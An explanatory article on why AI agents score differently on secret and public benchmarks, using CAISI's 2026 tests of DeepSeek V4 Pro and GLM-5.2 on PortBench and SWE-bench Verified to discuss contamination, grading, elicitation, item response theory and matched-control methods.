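# Why secret AI agent tests and public benchmarks disagree, and how outsiders can judge the explanations

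## What goes into an agent's score, and what counts as a disagreement

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It can open files, run commands or search the web, then look at the result and choose its next step. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring how well agents work, and an agent's score is usually the percentage of tasks it completes. Developers announce new models with scores on well-known benchmarks, many of which anyone can download. Some evaluators, including government institutes, also test models on unpublished tasks, and the results do not always match. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the federal government, ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on two software benchmarks. It scored 74% on the public benchmark and 44% on the secret one.

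A *secret suite* is a set of agent tasks whose contents the evaluator does not publish. A *divergence* is a result on a secret suite that differs from what one would expect given the model's public scores. A divergence has five main possible explanations: the public tasks leaked into training, the secret tasks are of a different kind, the secret tests apply a stricter standard, one side got better performance out of the model, or the evaluator made a mistake. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how a score is produced.

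### One task from prompt to verdict

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a task as a single test with set inputs and a success criterion. In an invented example, a small program called addtime reads a file of durations, one per line ("1h30m", "45m"), and prints the total. It crashes if the file contains a blank line. The task's author puts the program and its existing tests into an isolated copy of a computer system, called the task environment, and writes a prompt: "addtime crashes on files with blank lines. Fix it."

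A language model can only produce text. The software around it, called the *scaffold*, turns that text into action. The scaffold sends the model the prompt and a description of three tools, for reading files, editing files and running commands. The model replies with a request to read the source code. The scaffold fetches the code, adds it to the conversation and calls the model again. On later turns, the model runs addtime on a file with a blank line, and the program crashes. The model then edits one line so that the program skips blank lines, reruns the existing tests and reports that the job is finished. The scaffold would have stopped the model if it had still been working after, say, 40 turns. A test of an agent is therefore a test of the model and the scaffold together.

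The *grader* then determines whether the attempt counts as a success. Here it consists of two tests that the agent never saw. One checks that a blank line leaves the total unchanged, and the other checks that files without blank lines still give the old answer. Both pass, so the task scores 1; if either had failed, it would have scored 0. SWE-bench Verified, the public benchmark in the CAISI comparison, is graded in much the same way, and its 500 tasks come from real bug reports in Python projects. Other graders give partial credit, or use a second language model to judge the work against a written rubric.

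A small change to the grader can reverse the verdict. Suppose the author also wanted addtime to print a warning for each blank line and tested for this, but forgot to mention it in the prompt. The same sensible repair would now fail. This happens in practice. Anthropic describes tasks in the public benchmark Terminal-Bench whose tests depended on a script being at a particular file path, although the instructions didn't specify a path.

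The "hidden tests" in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) are hidden only from the agent during the run. Tencent publishes them with the rest of the benchmark, so the benchmark is not a secret suite.

### Why some evaluators keep tasks secret, and what outsiders lose

Tests are usually kept secret because models train on a large part of the public internet, which may include a public task and its answer. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an early warning from 2023: GPT-4 solved all ten of a set of older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. A developer can also tune a model towards a test it knows. The British government's AI Safety Institute (2024) kept the details of its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed", and withheld some results for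 national security reasons. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, has a newer programme that runs volunteers' models on data the agency keeps sequestered. NIST's *AITE FAQs*, which describe the programme, warn that its results may not carry over to new data and tasks.

Test tasks are hard to keep secret. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's online service has to send the full text of every task, and the developer can log it. If anyone can download the model's weights, the evaluator can avoid this by running the model without the developer's service, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

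When a test is private, outsiders cannot rerun it or read the failed attempts to see whether the agent or the grader was at fault. They also have to trust that the tasks never leaked. Conflicts of interest become harder to rule out too. Truong and colleagues point to Scale AI, which supplies training data to model developers and also ranks models on its own private tests, so its clients' models may have practised on similar material. They propose keeping a benchmark's content (questions, answers, scoring rules) private and making its design public, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. An evaluator can also publish a hash of the secret file, a short fingerprint that would expose any later change without revealing the tasks.

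### The parts of a score

An agent's score depends on the model's ability, the tasks, the grader, the effort put into getting good work out of the model, and any mistakes in the measurement. Each of the five explanations for a disagreement concerns one of these factors. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calls a public score the output of "three coupled measurements": whether the model has already seen the tasks, whether the tests can catch a wrong answer, and whether the tasks represent the work somebody wants done.

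*Contamination* occurs when a model, or its developers' tuning, is exposed to benchmark tasks or answers, which raises the public score without raising general ability. In the invented example, the real fix to addtime was on the internet for years and the model reproduces it from memory. Jarmak describes a less obvious route that needs no leak into the training data. A team repeatedly tests its agent on the same public suite, keeps the changes that raise the score and drops those that lower it, and so gradually fits the agent to that suite.

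The *task distribution* explanation is that the two suites draw on different mixes of kinds, lengths and difficulties of task. A model can be good at repairing one line of addtime and mediocre at rewriting the whole program in another programming language, without anyone having done anything wrong. Much the same is true of the grader explanation, which is that the secret suite requires more of a solution, as with the unmentioned warning message, or that the public suite accepts work it should reject.

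*Elicitation* is the effort to get a model's best performance through the scaffold, the prompts, the number of tokens (chunks of text) it can read and write, and the number of attempts it gets. The research group Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold alone shifted scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

*Evaluator error* is a mistake in running, serving, scoring or reporting the test, not a defensible choice of method. Epoch AI found that some companies hosting open models returned empty answers or cut answers off early, and that hosts served a newer model noticeably worse than an established one. Secrecy may make this problem worse, because an evaluator with secret tasks has a reason to avoid the developer's own service, which is the natural reference for how a model should behave.

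More than one of these explanations can be true at once, so the task with any disagreement is to estimate how much each contributes. SWE-bench Verified shows two of them together. Jarmak recounts an OpenAI audit that found flawed tests in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined. The audit also found that leading models reproduced details of the solutions when given only a task's identifier. Tests that reject good repairs lower a public score and contamination raises it, so the two effects can partly cancel. This overlap makes a single finding hard to interpret. One earlier study found that models were much better at naming the right file to edit on SWE-bench Verified than on other tasks, which suggests memorization. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) objects that the mix of code repositories, the length of the bug reports or the complexity of the repairs could contribute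 to the same gap.

### Chance, odds and difficulty

Before any of that, some differences are just luck. Suppose an agent would pass exactly half of all tasks of a certain sort, and the evaluator draws 100 of them. The standard error of the score, its typical distance from the true rate, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. About 95 such suites in 100 would give the agent a score between 40% and 60%. For the difference between two independent scores of this kind the standard error is about 7 points. With 500 tasks, the error of a single score shrinks to 2.2 points.

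NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact tasks in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar tasks. The 5-point figure applies to generalized accuracy, which is normally what a reader cares about. Scores also vary between runs on the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified and found a gap of between 2.2 and 6.0 points between an agent's best and worst runs. Some variation remained even when they set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero. The 5-point figure already includes this variation, because each pass or fail reflects both which task was drawn and the luck of the run. A fall of 30 points is far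 too large to be luck unless the secret suite is tiny, but a difference of four or five points between two models may well be due to chance.

When an evaluator runs two models on the same suite, subtracting their results task by task gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because a task that is easy for one tends to be easy for the other. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference in the 100-task example drops from 7 points to 5. Outsiders usually cannot use this method because they see only overall averages, and, as Jarmak notes, nobody can recover the task-by-task relationship from those.

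Another drawback of percentages is that a point is not worth the same everywhere on the scale. An agent that goes from 95% to 98% eliminates more than half of its remaining failures, while one that goes from 50% to 53% eliminates only 6%. Statisticians account for this by converting percentages to *logits*. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A score of 50% is even odds, or 0 logits, while 73% is about 1 logit, 88% about 2, and 95% about 3.

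*Item response theory*, or IRT, uses this scale to estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task from the record of who solved what. It began as a way of analysing exams. CAISI uses the simplest version, which has one parameter per task:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that the model solves the task, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts logits to a probability. A model with θ = 1.5 succeeds 73% of the time on a task with δ = 0.5, because its ability is 1 logit above the task's difficulty. On a task with δ = 2.5, its ability is 1 logit below the difficulty, and it succeeds 27% of the time. CAISI's published ability scale is a rescaled version of this one, in which 200 points triple the odds of success, equivalent to about 1.1 logits.

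Under this formula, the same increase in difficulty can lower two models' scores by different amounts. Take two models with abilities of 2 and 1, and a public suite whose tasks all have a difficulty of −1. The models score 95% and 88%, so they look nearly equal. On a secret suite whose tasks all have a difficulty of 1.5, they score 62% and 38%. The weaker model has lost 50 points and the stronger one 33, although there was no leak and each fell by exactly 2.5 logits. The weaker model's larger drop is therefore not evidence that it memorised the public tasks. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a benchmark score is an average over a particular spread of difficulties, so the gap between two models depends on that spread as well as on the models.

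### Three kinds of disagreement

Models can perform about as well on secret tasks as on public ones. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive domains, has a public and a private part. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two parts had a correlation of about 0.97, and the typical gap between them was smaller than the statistical error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks, of which roughly 15% are public. METR, which measures the length of tasks that agents can complete, says models typically perform similarly on the public and private ones.

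In one kind of disagreement, every model scores lower on the secret suite, by similar amounts in logits. A harder mix of tasks, a stricter grader, or a smaller token budget for everyone would cause this. Contamination could too, if all the models had seen the public tasks.

Under the one-parameter formula, the more capable model has the better chance on every task, so a change in difficulty alone can reverse the ranking of two models only by luck. If the ranking reverses by more than luck would explain, either the suites test different abilities or something has treated the models unequally. Different abilities are a plausible explanation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks, assumes that a single number captures a model's capability but concedes that this is not really true.

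Finally, one model's score may fall further than those of its peers, whether or not the ranking changes. People who suspect that a developer trained on the test usually have this pattern in mind, but a scaffold that suits the model badly, or a fault in how the evaluator served it, would look the same from outside. Detecting the pattern requires *reference models*, which are other models that the same evaluator ran on both suites.

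In CAISI's figures, whether DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell further than it should have depends on which of the other three models is the right comparison. It fell 30 points, from 74% on SWE-bench Verified to 44% on the secret suite, PortBench. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini lost a similar 32 points, from 73% to 41%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 lost 19, from 79% to 60%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost only 3, from 81% to 78%. The four models rank in the same order on both suites, so there is no change of ranking to explain.

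The public score also depends on who runs the test. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. Someone who subtracts a secret test score from the developer's own published score is therefore also measuring the difference between two evaluators. The same evaluator produced both the 74% and the 44%, so that drop doesn't include a difference between evaluators.

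## A government test of DeepSeek V4 Pro and the readings of it

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. Its main finding was that the model was about 8 months behind the frontier, the most capable models then available. On CAISI's tests, it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about 8 months old. CAISI read DeepSeek's own published benchmark results as putting the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about 2 months old.

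*DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's technical paper gave a more modest summary than its scores suggest, placing V4 behind the leading models "by approximately 3 to 6 months". Going by that summary, the government's and DeepSeek's estimates of the lag differ by 2 to 5 months, rather than the 6 months implied by DeepSeek's scores.

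### The scores

CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains. The table shows the four that the argument mostly depends on. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI used the "semi-private" part, which a few outside parties may have seen. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text.

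| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | public | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | secret | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | semi-private | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | public | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (partly estimated) |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes CTF-Archive-Diamond, which the agency built, as a public benchmark with 285 challenges drawn from a platform that Arizona State University developed. DeepSeek V4 Pro was well behind Opus 4.6 on this benchmark too, so whatever held the model back does not operate only on secret tasks. DeepSeek's own report left out all three benchmarks on which the model did badly.

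On the other five benchmarks, which cover science and mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 1 point behind Opus 4.6 to 5 points ahead. These close scores are limited evidence of parity, because every model scored at least 87% on four of the five, which leaves little room for a stronger model to score higher.

CAISI used the item response theory described above to combine the results into an ability estimate for each model. The estimates were 1,260 for GPT-5.5, 999 for Opus 4.6, 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 749 for GPT-5.4 mini. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds were about a third of Opus 4.6's and about a thirteenth of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5, the model behind the 8-month figure, is missing from the published table, so outsiders cannot see how it did on PortBench.

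### What CAISI disclosed and what it withheld

In May, CAISI described the content of PortBench in one sentence, saying that it tests whether a model can port command-line tools (programs that people run by typing commands) to other programming languages, given a working version in one language. The addtime program from the earlier example would be a very small case. The agent might receive it in Python and have to write a Rust version that behaves the same way.

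CAISI was more forthcoming about how it ran the tests. Its scaffold was the standard ReAct agent, a plain loop of tool calls, in Inspect, a testing framework from the British government's AI institute. Each attempt had a budget of 1 million "weighted tokens" on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and half that on SWE-bench Verified. The weights, which CAISI repeated in July, count every token the model writes in full, each new token it reads at 23%, and all input, including text the scaffold sends again on every turn, at a further 2%. An agent that wrote 500,000 tokens and read 1 million new ones, with 10 million tokens of input in total, would have used

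500,000 + 0.23 × 1,000,000 + 0.02 × 10,000,000 = 930,000

and would be close to its limit.

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on servers it rented, using the settings DeepSeek recommends. It checked the installation by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions. CAISI also wrote that it had "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite", which would rule out picking benchmarks after seeing the results, but it offered no dated plan that would let anyone verify this.

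The scoring rule for PortBench was not published until July. CAISI reports "the maximum percentage of hidden test cases that the ported implementation passed". The model could therefore have scored 44% while finishing very few tasks, if it got a good part of the way on most of them. CAISI does not explain what the maximum is taken over, which might be several attempts or several versions of the program within one attempt. It also does not explain how partial credit enters its ability estimates, although the formula it gives is for tasks that a model either solves or fails.

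CAISI has not published a sample task, the names of the tools, the languages, the number of attempts, the results or estimated difficulties of individual tasks, any record of a failed attempt, or a hash of the task files.

It has not even given the number of tasks, but the standard errors in the July document put a rough ceiling on it. When scores between 0 and 1 have an average of m, their variance can be at most m(1 − m), which happens when every task is all or nothing. DeepSeek V4 Pro's PortBench score was 43.8% with a standard error of 5.4 points. If CAISI calculated that error across independent tasks in the usual way, the number of tasks is at most about

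0.438 × 0.562 / 0.054² ≈ 84.

Partial credit normally reduces the variance, so the real number of tasks is probably lower. PortBench is thus much smaller than SWE-bench Verified, of which CAISI used 489 problems, but it is still large enough that luck is a poor explanation for a 30-point drop.

### GLM-5.2 in July

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The company placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at its release, but put its overall capabilities level with those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In reply to Z.ai's claim about coding, CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 had done significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on "an uncontaminated CAISI-created software-engineering benchmark" (PortBench). The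 July results, with standard errors, were as follows:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 43.8 ± 5.4 |

GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from a different company, fell by 34 points between the two benchmarks, slightly more than DeepSeek V4 Pro. The similar drop makes it less likely that the May result came from a quirk of DeepSeek's model or a fault in how CAISI installed it.

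The American model Opus 4.8 scored 8 points higher on the public benchmark than Opus 4.6 had in May, but almost the same on PortBench, the secret one. Public scores can evidently rise without PortBench scores rising, and this isn't limited to models from Chinese developers.

### CAISI's reading and the objections to it

CAISI reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro "scores better on DeepSeek's self-reported evaluations than on CAISI evaluations", and describes PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as "held-out and uncontaminated". It never accuses DeepSeek of training on test tasks, but readers will naturally infer that the public scores are inflated and the secret ones are closer to the truth. CAISI's evidence is compatible with that inference, and also with the model being worse at long porting jobs than at short repairs.

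The most detailed objection came two weeks later from Florian Brand, who writes with Nathan Lambert at Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models closely. In a section written mainly by Brand, *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) attributes the "huge" difference in ability estimates to three benchmarks and questions each one. CAISI had run only a subset of CTF-Archive-Diamond on DeepSeek V4 Pro and extrapolated the rest. PortBench is private. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI averaged the scores differently from the public leaderboard.

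Brand is right that these three benchmarks carry a lot of weight. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. Among the nine benchmarks in its table, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond are each alone in their domain, so each counts for a fifth of the total. PortBench shares the software domain with SWE-bench Verified, so it counts for a tenth. Together the three make up half the total, though the exact shares may differ because CAISI's full calculation drew on seven further benchmarks. PortBench is therefore a fairly small part of the 8-month figure, despite the attention it gets. Most of the weight Brand objects to belongs to a public benchmark and a semi-private one.

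The individual complaints are weaker. CAISI applied its ARC-AGI-2 averaging to every model, so the comparison between models is still valid even if the percentages do not match the leaderboard's. The extrapolation estimates the model's ability from the challenges it attempted, then computes how many of the others a model of that ability would probably solve. This makes the 32% less certain than the other scores, but gives no reason to think it is too low.

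Brand also objects to the setup. CAISI gave each model a command line and a simple loop with a fixed token budget, but developers train their models to work in richer scaffolds such as Claude Code or OpenCode. Brand argues that such tests make porting software look impossible when people are already doing it with AI, and points to Bun, a large JavaScript tool that had recently moved from the language Zig to Rust with a million lines of changes. The example does not quite fit PortBench, since GPT-5.5 scored 78% there in the same plain loop. CAISI published nothing that would show whether the loop lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's score more than GPT-5.5's.

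As an alternative, Brand points to Epoch AI's capabilities index, which also uses item response theory but on a different set of benchmarks. On that index, the gap between open and closed models has stayed at roughly 3 to 7 months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the upper end of that range is close to CAISI's estimate of 8. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's separate analysis of hacking ability at Epoch AI, found a similar lag for a later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3. Compared with these estimates, a lag of 8 months looks somewhat high and a lag of 2 months looks much too low.

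Brand and Lambert both consider the benchmarks imperfect, but they openly disagree about the gap, with Lambert thinking the closed models are further ahead than Brand does. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, written shortly before DeepSeek V4 Pro came out, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus "slightly more on benchmarks" than the leading American ones because they want to appear close behind. Lambert also describes how they might keep up on familiar tests. The leading American companies pay very large sums for new training tasks and datasets, which other developers later buy at a steep discount, and this helps those developers on benchmarks that resemble material already on the market. Yet Lambert calls it "incredibly naive" to attribute the Chinese models' success to overfitting alone, and considers them "genuinely strong models" that are less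 robust in long sessions. If this is right, a secret benchmark would expose a real weakness even though the developer hadn't cheated.

### Whether a US agency's secret tests favour US models

CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) lists supporting the adoption of American AI abroad and tracking competition with China among CAISI's focus areas. CAISI's results may also have commercial consequences. A proposal in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, would have the US government write security standards for AI models with American developers, and predicts that on present evidence "no Chinese model would come close" to meeting them. People who distrust CAISI's motives cannot check PortBench for themselves.

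The suspicion could be right even if CAISI acted in good faith. CAISI says it fixed its benchmarks in advance, but it could still have chosen a kind of task that American developers happen to train for. It also downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, but reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so PortBench tasks left the agency's own systems only when it tested American models. Nobody has shown that either company kept or trained on those tasks, but the word "uncontaminated" is easier to defend for DeepSeek V4 Pro than for GPT-5.5.

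Other evidence counts against deliberate bias. The American model GPT-5.4 mini scored below DeepSeek V4 Pro on PortBench. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a special prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. An agency trying to make Chinese models look bad would be unlikely to use that prompt. Outsiders will find it much harder to rule out a subtler bias in the choice of tasks.

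### What CAISI has published since

In May, CAISI promised to describe PortBench in depth later and to explain its statistical method more fully "in the near future". The description of PortBench does not seem to have appeared, and the July document added little about the benchmark beyond its scoring rule. The agency has since changed its name. In late November 2026 the renamed centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment and listed no account of PortBench. The centre continues to publish on testing methods, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, invites comments on a draft about a different subject, measuring how much AI systems add to what people can do.

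CAISI has tested at least one more Chinese model, though not on PortBench. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the British institute, covered only the hacking abilities of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark for building working attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's July document had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9, and neither document explains the difference.

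## The case that public tasks leaked into training

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source Python projects and date from 2023 or earlier. The bug reports, the fixes that maintainers accepted and the tests that now grade the agent are all public on the code-hosting site GitHub. Models trained on public code have very likely seen many of the answers. PortBench has never been public. A model that relied on memory would do well on SWE-bench Verified and worse on PortBench, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did in CAISI's tests.

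### Four routes to a higher public score

A public task leaks most directly when its solution appears in the training text, as in the addtime example. An agent that looks up the answer online during the test is a separate problem. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 15,000 clean examples. They deliberately contaminated another copy by training it on a slightly smaller set that included six science and mathematics benchmarks, each repeated three times. The contaminated copy averaged 53% on those benchmarks and the clean one 42%. That is a large effect, but a third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61%.

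Keeping tasks secret prevents them from leaking into training unless they get out during testing. To test commercial models, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had to send their unpublished problems through the developers' online services. They believed that developers typically don't train on such traffic, but they held back a few finished problems as a check. If a later model did much better on the problems they had sent than on the ones they had kept, that would point to a leak. Secure enclaves, a kind of sealed hardware, could prevent leaks during testing.

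Secret tasks can also have public answers. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark that asks agents to build whole codebases from a specification, uses real GitHub projects as its reference solutions. The paper reports the share of 12-token sequences in an agent's code that also occur in the original project. Three Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, each had an overlap above 50% on 24 to 30 tasks, while eight other models did not exceed 50% on any task. CAISI has not said where PortBench's command-line tools come from. If they are well-known open-source programs, some models may have memorized the originals or existing ports of them.

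A developer can delete a benchmark from the training data and still leave near-copies, the same problems in other words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that near-copies were widespread in the training data of the open model Olmo 3, even though its developers had tried hard to filter them out. In controlled experiments, training on near-copies raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by up to 22 points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat. The researchers also found gains on held-out items from the same benchmark. Near-copies would therefore also inflate scores on a secret set of tasks from that benchmark, and comparing public and secret scores would miss part of the inflation. Scores on a different kind of secret suite, like PortBench, are inflated less, so the comparison is more likely to reveal the problem.

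Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward if the tests pass. This takes thousands of tasks, and some collections closely resemble the benchmark. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) offers 21,336 Python tasks from 3,468 GitHub repositories as training material. Each task has a bug report, a working environment and tests, much as in SWE-bench. A model that trains on these tasks may never see one from SWE-bench Verified, but it gets a lot of practice at the same kind of work.

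Whether that counts as contamination is debatable. The model does get better at repairing Python projects, and the public score is inflated only if readers take it to measure programming in general. New tasks of the same kind would not expose the practice, because the model has practised for those too. A secret suite of a different kind would show a gap, but the gap would look the same as an ordinary difference between two kinds of work.

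In the last route, described by Jarmak, developers keep whatever changes raise the public score. Badertdinov and colleagues note that teams often tune their scaffolds on parts of SWE-bench, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers use benchmark results to choose which saved version of a model to release. A secret suite avoids this problem unless the evaluator reports scores to developers often enough to guide their choices. CAISI ran both software benchmarks in its own plain scaffold, so a scaffold tuned to SWE-bench cannot have produced DeepSeek V4 Pro's 74%, though choices that shaped the model's weights could have contributed.

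### What the models remember

OpenAI first saw signs of contamination in its own models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new parameter, edit_only, which the bug report does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from around version 4.1 of the web framework Django.

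OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the answer and had up to 15 turns to try different approaches. One judging model rated how much the questioned model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition added by the real fix after seeing a fragment of one bug report. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix and its line numbers when given little more than the task's identifier.

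A model could not plausibly guess line numbers, so at least some of the tasks were in the training data of all three models. But OpenAI published only a handful of striking transcripts and did not report how many tasks each model had memorized. The finding supports the view that SWE-bench Verified is contaminated, but all three models are American, so it gives no reason to single out DeepSeek.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four models for recall of public tasks, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is from the same family as V4 Pro. Human experts revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece and checked whether it gave correct details that they had not yet disclosed. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of tasks. This figure includes cases in which the model named only the right file or function, which a good programmer who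 knows Django might manage without having seen the repair. For more than 18% of tasks, the models recalled actual lines of the repair or details of the tests, which are much harder to produce without having seen them.

### Measuring inflation with a matched control

Remembering a task is not the same as gaining points from it, since the model might have solved the task anyway. To measure the gain, researchers need a *matched control*, a set of unpublished tasks that somebody has built by the same procedure as the public benchmark and checked to be equally hard. Then

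inflation = public score − matched-control score.

PortBench is not a matched control for SWE-bench Verified, because porting a program is a different job from repairing one. If M is the score that DeepSeek V4 Pro would get on a true matched control, its 30-point drop splits into two parts:

74 − 44 = (74 − M) + (M − 44).

The first bracket is inflation and the second is everything else, including harder tasks, a stricter grader and a poorly suited scaffold. For contamination to explain the whole drop, M would have to be 44, which means the model would have to fail more than half of a set of new bug reports just like the old ones.

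In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI built one of the best-known controls. Their secret test, GSM1k, has 1,205 new problems modeled on GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems. They asked the problem writers to match the number of steps in the originals, then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so the new set was no harder. Two language models older than GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

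Some models' scores dropped by as much as 8 points on GSM1k, and the Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every size. The leading models of the time barely dropped. Zhang and colleagues lean towards explaining this by saying that a strong enough model can solve new problems even if it has also seen the old ones. If so, exposure matters least when the model could solve the tasks anyway, as may be true of easy public tasks.

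Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set a stricter standard. They wrote a control for part of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and called it a "retro-holdout" because they made it years after the original. It had to pass four checks:

- Models released before TruthfulQA must score about the same on both sets.
- A measure of how similar the questions are in meaning must not separate the sets.
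- A language model trained to sort questions into old and new must do no better than chance. It got 53.7% right, against 50% by chance.
- People must not be able to pick out the new question from a group of three. They managed 31.3%, against 33.3% by chance.

Haimes and colleagues tested 20 models, some of which scored as much as 16 points lower on the control. GPT-4 lost 11.1 points, so this time a leading model was affected. The researchers also ran their checks on the 50 GSM1k problems that were public at the time. Their sorting model distinguished these from the originals slightly but significantly better than chance, although people had failed to do so.

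Passing the checks only means that they detected no difference. In the difficulty check, the uncertainty was about 3 points for one of the older models and 7 to 8 for the other two, so the check could have missed a small difference in difficulty. Haimes and colleagues also point out that older models are usually weak, and a weak model can do equally badly on two sets even if a strong model would score very differently on them. This is a serious problem for agent benchmarks, because models from before SWE-bench could solve hardly any of its tasks.

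A control also has to be large. Suppose M is 68%, so that the true inflation is 6 points. With the 489 public tasks CAISI used and 100 new ones, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.74 × 0.26/489 + 0.68 × 0.32/100) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 points, almost as large as the inflation itself. Reducing it to 3 points would take more than 400 new tasks.

### Fresh tasks and disguised ones

Badertdinov and colleagues at Nebius built SWE-rebench, which collects recent bug reports and repairs from GitHub, partly to supply new tasks for testing. They compare the tasks' dates with each model's release date. They ran seven open models five times each, in the same scaffold, on SWE-bench Verified and on tasks from March and April 2025. All seven did worse on the new tasks. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 fell from 39.7% to 21.3%, or 0.9 logits (log-odds). Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B fell from 11.3% to 9.3%.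 That drop is also smaller in logits, at 0.2, so the model's low starting score does not explain the difference.

The March version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.5 points higher than the December version on SWE-bench Verified but slightly lower on the March and April tasks, which suggests that some of the public improvement did not carry over. This is only a hint, because the March version was 2.6 points ahead on tasks from January.

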